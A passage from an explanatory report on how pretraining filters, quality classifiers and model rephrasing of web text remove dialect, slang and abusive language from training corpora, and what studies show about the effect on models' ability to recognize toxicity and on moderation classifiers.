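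Developers use language identification software to keep pages in the language they want. C4 includes only pages that such software rated at least 99% likely to be English. A thread that mixes English with Nigerian Pidgin might fail this test.

C4's formatting rules dropped every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark. The rules were meant to remove menus and buttons, but they also removed short replies such as "nah mate" and any one-line comment without closing punctuation.

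C4's word filter was stricter and dropped any page containing a word on a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". One listed word in a page's fiftieth comment therefore removed the other 49 comments too, including any dialect words such as "youse". The list, originally meant to keep a search engine's autocomplete suggestions clean, includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

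Many developers add a quality classifier, a model that compares each page with text they trust, such as Wikipedia, and drops pages that differ too much. Others score pages for educational value, so an argument about a bridge would score low. A toxicity filter drops sentences or pages that a classifier rates as abusive.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, probably does the least harm to rare forms. A much-quoted insult loses its copies, but one example remains.

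### What the C4 word list removed

The word list removed 7.6% of C4's pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of its tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues took a sample of 100,000 pages that the blocklist had removed and sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, the blocklist was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

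They also estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The list removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English check C4 texts that the same model had labelled as their dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the model had given a 50% to 60% probability of being in it, but in only 23% of those given more than 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The word list may have removed so many pages labelled "African American English" partly because it removes pages about hip hop.

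A second measurement suggests that filtering also removed text in the dialect. Deas and colleagues used separate software to look for 17 grammatical constructions, and all of them became less frequent after the word list was applied. The most common one before filtering, the missing "is" in sentences like "he running", became much less common. A word list can't target a missing word, so the construction declined because it appeared on the same pages as words on the list.

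### Quality filters remove more than toxicity filters

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl. They looked only at text that mentions people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many of those mentions each filter removed. The ranges cover four groups: men and women of Western origin, and men and women of post-colonial origin.

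| Filter | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier: Perspective | 0.11–0.13% |
| Toxicity classifier: profanity-check | 0.21–0.89% |
| Toxicity classifier: FastText | 0.3–0.9% |
| Word list: hate speech | 0.4–0.9% |
| Word list: the one used for C4 | 1.6–4.2% |
| Quality classifier: similarity to Wikipedia | 11.2–17.2% |
| Quality classifier: similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 33.1–44.6% |

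The C4 list looks milder here because the researchers removed single sentences instead of whole pages. Word lists are also crude. The most frequent matches included "dick" on the C4 list and "married to" on the hate-speech list. The sentences were chosen because they named a person, so "dick" may often have been a first name.

Quality classifiers removed the most text, but they kept a larger share of the sentences that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged than of sentences overall. The classifier based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of flagged ones (the paper's text gives the second figure as 93.5%). The one based on Reddit links kept 55% and 69.3%. Sentences about well-known people are mostly ordinary prose, so these results are weak evidence about dialect.

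Quality filtering seems to severely reduce the share of dialect in training text. Deas and colleagues found that pages labelled African American English made up 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.03% of FineWeb, a more selective one. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only FineWeb's most educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, or about one page in 110,000. The labels are unreliable, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold drop between FineWeb and its own subset.

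They also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of pages labelled African American English and White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the African American English pages lower scores. Surprisingly, two of the other three were quality filters that use Wikipedia as a model of good text. The number of pages a filter would remove depends on the threshold the developer sets.

Newer filters are meant to separate harmful text from text about harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort three million pages into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page discusses a harm, as in a news report on extremism, while a toxic page promotes it. The toxic share was 4.1% in Common Crawl, 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb.

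The lower figure for C4 comes mainly from toxic sexual content, which appeared on 2.2% of Common Crawl pages and 0.5% of C4 pages. Toxic hate and violence didn't fall, appearing on 0.2% of Common Crawl pages and 0.3% of C4 pages. The samples may come from different years, so this isn't an exact before-and-after comparison. Still, the pattern is consistent with filtering by a word list, which leaves in hateful text that avoids the listed words and removes even a friendly greeting if it contains one.

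The researchers then trained a filter, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.85 for toxic pages overall but only 0.51 for hate and violence. In that category, it found 44% of the toxic pages, and 41% of the pages it flagged had a different label. Many of its false alarms were pages that only reported an incident. GPT-4o's own labels for this category had an F1 score of only 0.67 against those of human experts. Mendu and colleagues left the effect on language models trained on the filtered text to future work.

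It is unclear how well any of this describes today's leading models, because their developers disclose little. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that recent ones describe filtering only vaguely. The reports for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early version of Claude didn't mention filtering out harmful text.

### Rewriting the web before training

Since 2024, developers have increasingly used a model to rephrase crawled pages and then trained on the results. The first well-known method was Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP). *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that WRAP used small models to turn web pages into cleaner formats, such as questions and answers, and made pretraining more than three times as fast. The paper also lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using rephrased text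 or gaining from it.

Developers often instruct models to make the kinds of changes that remove rare language. The "high-quality" prompt in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* calls for clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia. A model following it might turn the comment about the bridge into "Some residents doubted that the council would repair the bridge." A model asked for a question and answer might write "Did residents expect a repair? No." Both versions keep the fact but remove the commenter's voice.

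Rewriting can also remove detail. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, while the average page in the source corpus had 1,243. Part of the difference comes from a limit of 1,024 tokens on each rewrite.

Rephrased text now makes up a large part of some training corpora. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text for this mix, about a third of the total if all of it was included.

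*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a model by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes rephrasing pages from 110 crawls made between 2013 and 2025, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA had previously rephrased only its highest quality tier, but this time it also rephrased the second-highest. It used the third tier without rephrasing and left out everything below. The report also calls "daily conversations" uninformative. A set of pages translated into English contained some of these, and NVIDIA filtered the set again before releasing it, removing about 10.6% of its tokens.

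NVIDIA publishes most of this data, so its choices can affect many models. About 70% of the 12.5-trillion-token corpus in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from NVIDIA's collection, which includes code and ordinary web text as well as rephrased pages. For *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the developers repeated NVIDIA's best and rephrased tiers several times and left out the medium-quality pages.

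While the original pages stay in the corpus, rephrased pages only dilute rare forms, as any generated text would. If the developer drops the originals to make room, the rare forms in them are removed from the corpus.

### Why benchmarks reward it

Rephrasing training text improves benchmark scores. In one of DatologyAI's experiments, a small model trained twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5% across 14 benchmarks, while one trained once on the original and once on a rephrased version averaged 49.2%. DatologyAI sells this kind of data, but other researchers have also found gains.

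In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of rephrasing text. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on equal parts original and rephrased text and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. For comparison, they trained one model only on DCLM, the best unrephrased corpus they tested.

| Rephrased half of the training text | Average score |
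|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| None (DCLM only) | 13.77 |
| Continuations in the page's own style | 13.73 |
| Rewrites in the original author's voice | 13.72 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |

The formats that scored best leave the least room for a writer's own style. The two prompts that try to keep that style did no better than DCLM, so a developer guided by these scores has little reason to choose them. Niklaus and colleagues used their findings to build FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486 billion rephrased tokens.

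Their benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading, reasoning, maths and tables. A model could lose the meaning of "youse" and still do as well on most of these questions. Deas and colleagues likewise argue that developers have little incentive to keep African American English in training data, because they choose that data using benchmarks that are unlikely to contain the dialect.

Researchers measure some kinds of diversity. *BeyondWeb* reports that varied rephrasing methods become critical when training reaches a trillion tokens, and Niklaus and colleagues found that varied output matters more than consistent formatting. But a corpus can contain tutorials, tables and word problems and still have no slang. Nobody seems to have published how much profanity or dialect large-scale rephrasing removes, although anyone could count both in the open corpora.

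### Filters compared with public rewriting

The available figures measure different things, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Cause | What it affects | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Writers polish 2% of replies | Replies with profanity | 0.5–1.6% lose it |
| Writers polish 30% of replies | Replies with profanity | 8–25% lose it |
| C4's word list | Pages with a listed word | 100% |
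| C4's word list | Pages labelled African American English | 42% |
| Selecting educational pages from FineWeb | Share of pages labelled African American English | About 97% |
| Rephrased text makes up a third of the corpus | Frequency of any form the rephraser never writes | 33% |

If developers filter with a strict word list, public editing has almost no further effect on the listed swear words. For dialect, at the 53% removal rate measured for Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, the loss would be about 1% if writers polish 2% of their texts and 16% if they polish 30%. Both losses are well below the figures for filtering, even allowing for many wrong labels.

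Edits that an assistant makes before text is posted still matter for developers who filter lightly, and they are harder to undo than filtering. A developer who regrets using a word list can filter the raw crawl again, but if an assistant replaced "youse" in a comment before it was posted, no crawl contains the original.

### Keeping human text in the mix

The simplest remedy is to use old crawls. Dodge and colleagues published an unfiltered English version of the April 2019 crawl with 1.4 trillion tokens, nine times as many as the final C4. Some of this text is still machine-generated, because Google Patents, the largest source of text in C4, uses machine translation for foreign patents. But patents contain little slang anyway, and the forum posts in the crawl were written before people used chatbots to polish them.

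An old archive preserves rare forms only if developers don't run it through the same filters. It also lacks newer words, so developers need recent human text too.

Developers could guarantee some human text by setting a quota, a minimum share of the corpus. Experiments on rephrasing already mix in human text this way. *BeyondWeb* kept 60% ordinary web text, and Niklaus and colleagues kept 50%. But the human half in Niklaus and colleagues' main experiments came from pages with high scores for educational value. A quota filled with such pages would do almost nothing to preserve "youse". To protect rare language, the quota would have to reserve space for forum threads and writing by dialect speakers.

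More varied rephrasing may also help. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that drawing synthetic data from more varied sources can reduce the narrowing of a model's output, although it tested this in fine-tuning. Developers could also ask the rephrasing model for slang or dialect, but they might get caricatures, which web corpora already contain plenty of. Among C4 texts with features of African American English, annotators judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were marketing, such as a company account urging readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below".

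#### Weighting text by how human it looks

The remaining option is to estimate which texts people wrote and train on those more often. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector that gives each text a probability *q* of being machine-written. They then drew training texts at random, with each text's chance of selection proportional to

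(1 − *q*)^*b*

A higher *b* favours human-looking text more strongly. The researchers needed this adjustment because their detector leaned towards calling text machine-written.

They tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, over ten generations. In the main test, each generation trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text and output from the previous model, with no labels to tell them apart. By the last generation, weighting lowered perplexity on real Wikipedia text by 1.5% to 26% compared with training on all the text unweighted, depending on the model and its sampling settings.

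The weighted models even did better than models trained only on the human texts, perhaps partly because they trained on more text. The method drew 1.5 times as many samples as the mixed pool contained, which is three times the number of human texts.

A detector may mistake unusual human writing for machine output, so a method meant to preserve human language could remove some of its rarest examples. Suppose the detector gives an ordinary human article a *q* of 0.1 and a dialect post a *q* of 0.6. The post is then 44% as likely as the article to enter the training set if *b* is 1, and 9% as likely if *b* is 3.

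How often this would happen is unknown, because Drayson and colleagues tested the weighting only on Wikipedia text. Their detector's accuracy fell from 95% to 86% on kinds of text it hadn't seen in training, and dialect posts may well be unfamiliar to it. Another detection method flagged teenagers' posts as machine-written even though they predated ChatGPT. But assistants seldom write "youse", so a detector might learn to treat the word as a sign of a human author, and the post would then get more weight.

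Developers could easily estimate how often their detector mistakes human writing for machine text by running it on forum posts from before ChatGPT, since people wrote almost all of them. They could also exempt those posts from weighting, because their date is better evidence of a human author than any detector's score.

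## What models learn from harmful language in pretraining

Models pretrained on text with less abuse are worse at recognizing it, but the loss is usually small once developers train them further on labelled examples. The evidence comes from experiments that added or removed toxic text, mostly with models of one or two billion parameters. Nobody seems to have tested how well a model recognizes abuse when an assistant has rewritten the abusive passages in its training text.

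### What a toxicity filter costs

The best-known experiments are in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023). They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, changing one feature of the corpus at a time. To filter for toxicity, they scored every document from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a classifier trained on forum comments, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They also tried C4's word list and an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic documents.

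They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples for each test, so the results apply to models prepared much as a moderation classifier would be.

| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Change in toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | – |
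| Threshold of 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −9.0% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −35.0% |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −52.1% |
| Word list | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −25.6% |

(The four middle columns show how well the models identified toxic text.)

The strictest filter roughly halved the models' tendency to write toxic text and lowered their recognition of it by 5.2% on average. Most of that loss was on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. For models pretrained on another corpus, the Pile, the same threshold lowered recognition by only 2.7%.

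The word list is the most useful comparison for rewritten web text. It removes far more swearing than writing assistants plausibly could, and recognition still fell by only 0.4 to 2.4 points. Fine-tuning may have taught the models many of the missing words.

The runs were too expensive to repeat, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers also give two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 on round 3 of DynaHate. The inverse filter's largest gain was 2.0 points, so the support for their advice to use such a filter for recognition tasks is weak. The 8.6-point drop on round 4 of DynaHate under the strictest filter is much harder to explain by chance.

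The filtered models probably didn't do worse just because they had less text. When Longpre and colleagues used a quality filter that kept less than half of C4, recognition improved by 1.8%. That filter favours text resembling Wikipedia and books, and books had the most profanity of any source in the Pile. Leaving out books, about 7% of the Pile, lowered recognition by 1.3%.

This is mildly reassuring, since the insults in old novels remain no matter how people edit their posts today. But novels are a poor source for how people use "youse" on a local forum.

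### Further training on banned forums

In an earlier experiment, *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) took BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words, and trained it further on 1.48 million comments from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They then fine-tuned the original and the retrained model on three collections of labelled tweets.

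| Dataset | What counts as a positive case | BERT (F1) | HateBERT (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Any profanity or targeted offence | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| AbusEval | Language meant to insult a person or group | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| HatEval | Hate speech against migrants or women | 0.480 | 0.516 |

OffensEval and AbusEval contain the same tweets with different labels. In OffensEval, any swear word makes a tweet positive, and training on abusive forums produced a gain of only 0.006, which is within the variation between runs. The gain was larger on AbusEval, where the model had to tell insults from stray profanity. This suggests that the model mainly learned from the forums how people attack each other, since it could learn the common swear words from the labelled tweets.

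Only 17% of the comments contained a word that the researchers' dictionary rated as strongly offensive. Counting swear words would therefore miss much of what a model can learn from such forums and much of what an assistant might remove from them.

Caselli and colleagues didn't train a version of BERT on ordinary Reddit comments, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with informal writing in general.

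### Adding 4chan to the corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should keep some toxic text because it makes the finished model easier to control. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion weights, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They kept the amount of C4 text constant while raising 4chan's share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models for each mixture.

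The models then answered yes or no to whether ToxiGen texts were toxic, with four solved examples in the prompt. They did better as the share of 4chan text increased. General knowledge hardly changed. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, the MMLU exam score was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.8% with a 20% share.

Li and colleagues treat C4 as clean, but Mendu and colleagues found toxic content on 2.1% of its pages. Li and colleagues are therefore comparing models trained on a little toxic text with models trained on far more.

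#### Why rare concepts might blur together

The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Its internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. For a concept with direction *v*ᵢ, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

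*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* has length 1, so *E*ᵢ is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all others, and 1 if it is the same as or exactly opposite to another.

The researchers tested this on a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. A perfectly even arrangement would still have an entanglement of about 0.43, and the common patterns averaged around 0.8. A pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled at first, but its entanglement fell toward that average as the researchers added examples of it.

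If toxicity works the same way, a model that has read little abuse may represent it with nearly the same direction as something unrelated. To check this in the larger models, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier words. Probes in the model trained on 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average at identifying toxic texts (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). The interval is probably too narrow, since heads in the same model aren't independent. More importantly, the probes on a few heads were especially accurate.

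#### Easier to steer

Those heads are useful for activation steering, which an earlier experiment used to bring out African American English. Here the researchers shifted the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model wrote. They compared this with prompting the model for respectful text and with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The table shows the toxicity of the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss is the average prediction error on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to general language ability.

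| Treatment | No 4chan: ToxiGen | No 4chan: RTP | No 4chan: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
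| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4-only model when neither was treated, but less toxic when both were given any one of these treatments. The steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of their training text. At higher shares, their toxicity rose but stayed below that of the steered C4-only model.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering raised its loss more. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4-only model give about the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, because toxicity fell on both sets with almost no extra loss.

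Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4-only model and 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of these results concern what a model writes. The yes-or-no test and the probes matter more for moderation, but both used ToxiGen, whose texts are machine-generated, so they don't show how much better the 4chan models would be at judging real forum posts.

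### The topic without the wording

Deleting a toxic page removes its subject, slang and hostility together, while an assistant that polishes a hostile comment leaves the subject in place. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating these effects.

The researchers took a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, whose original corpus had been filtered for toxicity, and completed its pretraining on about four billion tokens. In some versions, they replaced up to 5% of that text with material from Reddit documents that had failed the filter. In one they used only the harmless sentences from those documents, and in another they used the whole documents. They then tested how well probes could identify toxic comments in Civil Comments, an archive of real comments from news sites that MEZZO also used.

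The harmless sentences didn't improve recognition, but the complete documents did. Familiarity with Reddit's topics and everyday style therefore can't explain the whole gain, as it might have in HateBERT. In separate, shorter runs, recognition kept improving as the researchers increased the toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens.

This is indirect evidence that a model learns little about abuse from a polished comment. But softening a hostile sentence, unlike deleting it, may leave some hostility in, as most of the assistants in MEZZO did, and a model might learn from that.

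Wang and colleagues also found that a model can learn about abuse without learning to write it. In their method, the model reads the toxic words but gets no reward for predicting them. Training counts only the penalties for the other words:

loss = −Σ log *p*(word | all earlier words), summed over the non-toxic words

Suppose one forum member insults another, and the reply is "Don't you dare call me that." Recognizing the insult helps a model predict the reply. Models trained this way recognized toxicity better than models trained normally on the same documents, and produced much less of it.

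If an assistant turns the insult into a polite disagreement before it is posted, the angry reply remains, but a model can no longer learn from it which words caused the anger. Whether this would confuse a model or just add a little noise is unknown.

### When developers rewrite the harmful text

Some developers rewrite toxic text on purpose, and this can make a model safer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of those pages. They then gave the models safety training, fine-tuned them on school mathematics to see whether the safety training lasted, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

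The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered pages and 43.8% for one pretrained only on the safest pages. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons as well lowered it to 20.0%.

These rewrites are very different from a writing assistant's edits. In one example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The harm is still explicit in the new text, whereas the polished comment about the bridge leaves no sign that anyone swore.

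Maini and colleagues didn't test how well their models recognize insults, and a model could be bad at this even if it refuses harmful requests well. Other work on rewriting has the same gap. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) fine-tuned models on detoxified hate speech, then measured the toxicity of their output and their general knowledge. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, compared rewriting toxic training sentences with deleting them, but measured social bias and grammar.

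Trhlik and colleagues' set-up could fill the gap with little computation. Their models train on about 100 million words, in which a classifier labelled 3.12% of sentences toxic, and one training run takes just over 30 hours on a single graphics processor. Someone could train one model on the corpus with the toxic sentences intact, another with those sentences polished and a third with them removed, then fine-tune all three to detect abuse. This would test the effect of the wording directly, though the result might not hold for models trained on trillions of words.

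### Slurs, intent and reclaimed words

A single recognition score combines several abilities, and losing abusive text may not affect them equally.

Knowing what a slur means is mostly vocabulary knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, such as dangerous biology, but works less well against general tendencies such as toxicity. If slurs behave like other facts, a model could lose the meaning of an obscure one and still detect hostility in general. But a few examples may be enough to learn a word. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. A model could similarly learn a slur's meaning from news reports and dictionaries that quote it.

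Rathi and Radford's experiment shows that a model can recognize a subject it knows little about. They removed medical text from pretraining, and their largest models scored around chance on medical exams. Yet these models learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on the unfiltered data. Abuse is probably harder to recognize this way because it isn't defined by its subject. A question about kidney disease looks medical whoever asks it, but "you people never learn" may be a joke between friends or an attack on an ethnic group.

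HateBERT's training seems to have helped it judge intent, but the benefit depended on the labels used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on OffensEval, HateBERT was better than BERT at finding abuse in AbusEval, and 55% of its flags were correct, compared with 51% of BERT's. After fine-tuning on HatEval, it did worse than BERT on AbusEval, and only 37% of its flags were correct, compared with 44% of BERT's. Caselli and colleagues point out that the datasets lack the surrounding conversation, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model understands intent in a real thread.

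Reclaimed and quoted slurs need a different kind of example. A member of a group may use a slur for that group as a friendly greeting, and a victim may repeat one to report it. Hostile forums are a poor source for learning about either use, and may teach a model the wrong associations. Li and colleagues listed the 50 words closest to each model's internal direction for toxicity. The list included "Gay" for the C4-only model, and "Jew" and "Jews" for the model also trained on 4chan. The researchers present the second list as a sign of better understanding because it contained about 11 toxic words instead of 6. But a model that associates a group's name with toxicity could also flag harmless posts by or about the group's members.

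None of these experiments reports a separate score for reclaimed or quoted slurs. To recognize these uses, a model probably needs examples of the same word used in friendly, neutral and hostile ways. Word-list filters remove all three kinds of example, and so do assistants that delete slurs regardless of context.

### How much later training can restore

Fine-tuning makes up for most of what a model missed in pretraining, at least on these tests. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model in their experiments, and all but the most strictly filtered scored within about three points of the unfiltered one on each dataset. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 150,000 examples of general instructions and answers, which improved toxicity recognition in every version, though the models trained with their method kept an advantage.

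How a dataset's labels define offensive language can affect a model's score much more than training on abusive text does. BERT scored 0.803 on OffensEval after fine-tuning on that dataset's own labels, and 0.572 after fine-tuning on HatEval, which counts only hate speech against migrants and women. Part of that 0.231 gap comes from differences between the two datasets' tweets, but the gap is far larger than the 0.006 that HateBERT gained from training on over a million abusive comments.

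A definition in the prompt might help in a similar way by specifying whether swearing counts as abuse, or whether to allow a slur that someone quotes to report it. It can't help with a slur that the model hasn't learned and the person writing the prompt doesn't know. These studies didn't vary the definition, so they don't measure how much it would restore. The four solved examples in Li and colleagues' prompt didn't remove the advantage of the models trained on more 4chan text.

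### From filtered corpora to an edited web

A rough calculation suggests that polishing alone would only slightly reduce models' ability to recognize common abuse. By the earlier estimate, if writers polished 30% of their replies, 8% to 25% of the replies with profanity would lose it. Filtering with the C4 word list removed all pages with listed words and lowered recognition by 1.8% on average. If the loss were proportional, removing a quarter of such language would lower recognition by about 0.5%. The true loss could be smaller, because a model usually learns more from the first examples of a word than from the thousandth.

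Large models also have far more abuse to learn from. The text added in Wang and colleagues' main experiment contained only 34 million tokens that the classifier rated as definitely toxic. Mendu and colleagues found toxic hate or violence on 0.2% of Common Crawl pages. The same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be 30 billion tokens. Even if filters and assistants together removed 99% of it, 300 million tokens would remain.

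We can't infer much from either calculation about a slur that occurs a few hundred times on the whole web, or about one that people invented after assistants became common. Longpre and colleagues ran experiments that are more relevant to new words. They pretrained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. None of the five tasks involved abuse. The 1.5-billion-weight model scored an average of 0.4 points lower for each year between its pretraining text and the test, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same period as the test. A year's gap between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered scores by 2.8 points. If the same holds for abuse, moderators would gain more from a set of recent labelled posts than from a model pretrained on a recent crawl.

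## How moderation classifiers fare with machine-written data

Classifiers trained on model-written abuse can work well, but they gain more on machine-written tests than on posts by people. Comparisons of older and newer language models show no clear loss in recognizing abuse, though these comparisons could easily miss a small one. Errors with dialect, reclaimed slurs and the word "you" are much better documented than any such loss.

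### From labelled posts to a classifier

Developers traditionally build a moderation classifier by collecting posts, paying people to label them, and fine-tuning a small pretrained model on the labeled posts. The classifier gives each new post a score, often from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold the platform has chosen, the platform removes the post or sends it to a human moderator.

A badly chosen threshold can make a decent classifier flag mostly harmless text. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier test of hate-speech detectors with thresholds they chose themselves. Among texts about gay people, Google's Perspective then flagged 87 hateful ones and 508 harmless ones. The problem didn't appear with the original study's thresholds.

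Language models can now write the example posts, label them, or judge users' posts directly. To have a model judge posts, a platform describes its rules in a prompt instead of collecting thousands of labels. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking every post this way is often too slow and expensive for large platforms, so these platforms typically reserve language models for hard cases such as sarcasm. Direct judging is still likely to spread, because Perspective shuts down at the end of 2026.

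### When models write the abuse

The most pessimistic result about model-written abuse comes from detoxification, the task of rewriting a rude sentence politely while keeping its meaning. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained versions of a small model to do this from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. People wrote the toxic sentences for some versions, and language models wrote them for others. The researchers tested every version on the same human data, with a score that combines politeness, preserved meaning and fluency.

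| Who wrote the toxic training sentences | Different insults | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 390 | 0.481 |
| Models, from the dataset's own neutral sentences | 293–367 | 0.428–0.459 |
| Models, from negative film reviews | 326–386 | 0.322–0.362 |

Pletenev and colleagues blame the models' narrower vocabulary of insults, but their results only partly support this. One set based on film reviews had 386 different insults, almost as many as the human data, yet its detoxifier scored 0.338, while the set with the fewest, 293, led to a score of 0.451. The largest drops in score, of up to 0.159, came with a sharp fall in preserved meaning, because adding insults to an already negative review often changed what it meant.

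The models also differed in how much they repeated a single swear word. The most common one made up 56% of all uses of the top five in Qwen3-32B's data, compared with 42% in the human data and 41% in Llama 3 8B's.

A detector can recognize a hostile post from its tone without knowing every insult in it, unlike a detoxifier, which has to find the exact words to replace.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared classifiers trained on real text with ones trained on text written by GPT-3.5. They found that the synthetic text worked worst on subjective tasks. A BERT classifier's F1 score fell from 95.3% to 89.3% for sorting news by topic, and from 97.0% to 56.0% for recognizing humour. The humour score fell only to 86.9% when GPT-3.5 had seen a few real examples before writing. None of the ten tasks was hate speech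 detection, which is also subjective.

#### Adding synthetic posts to human ones

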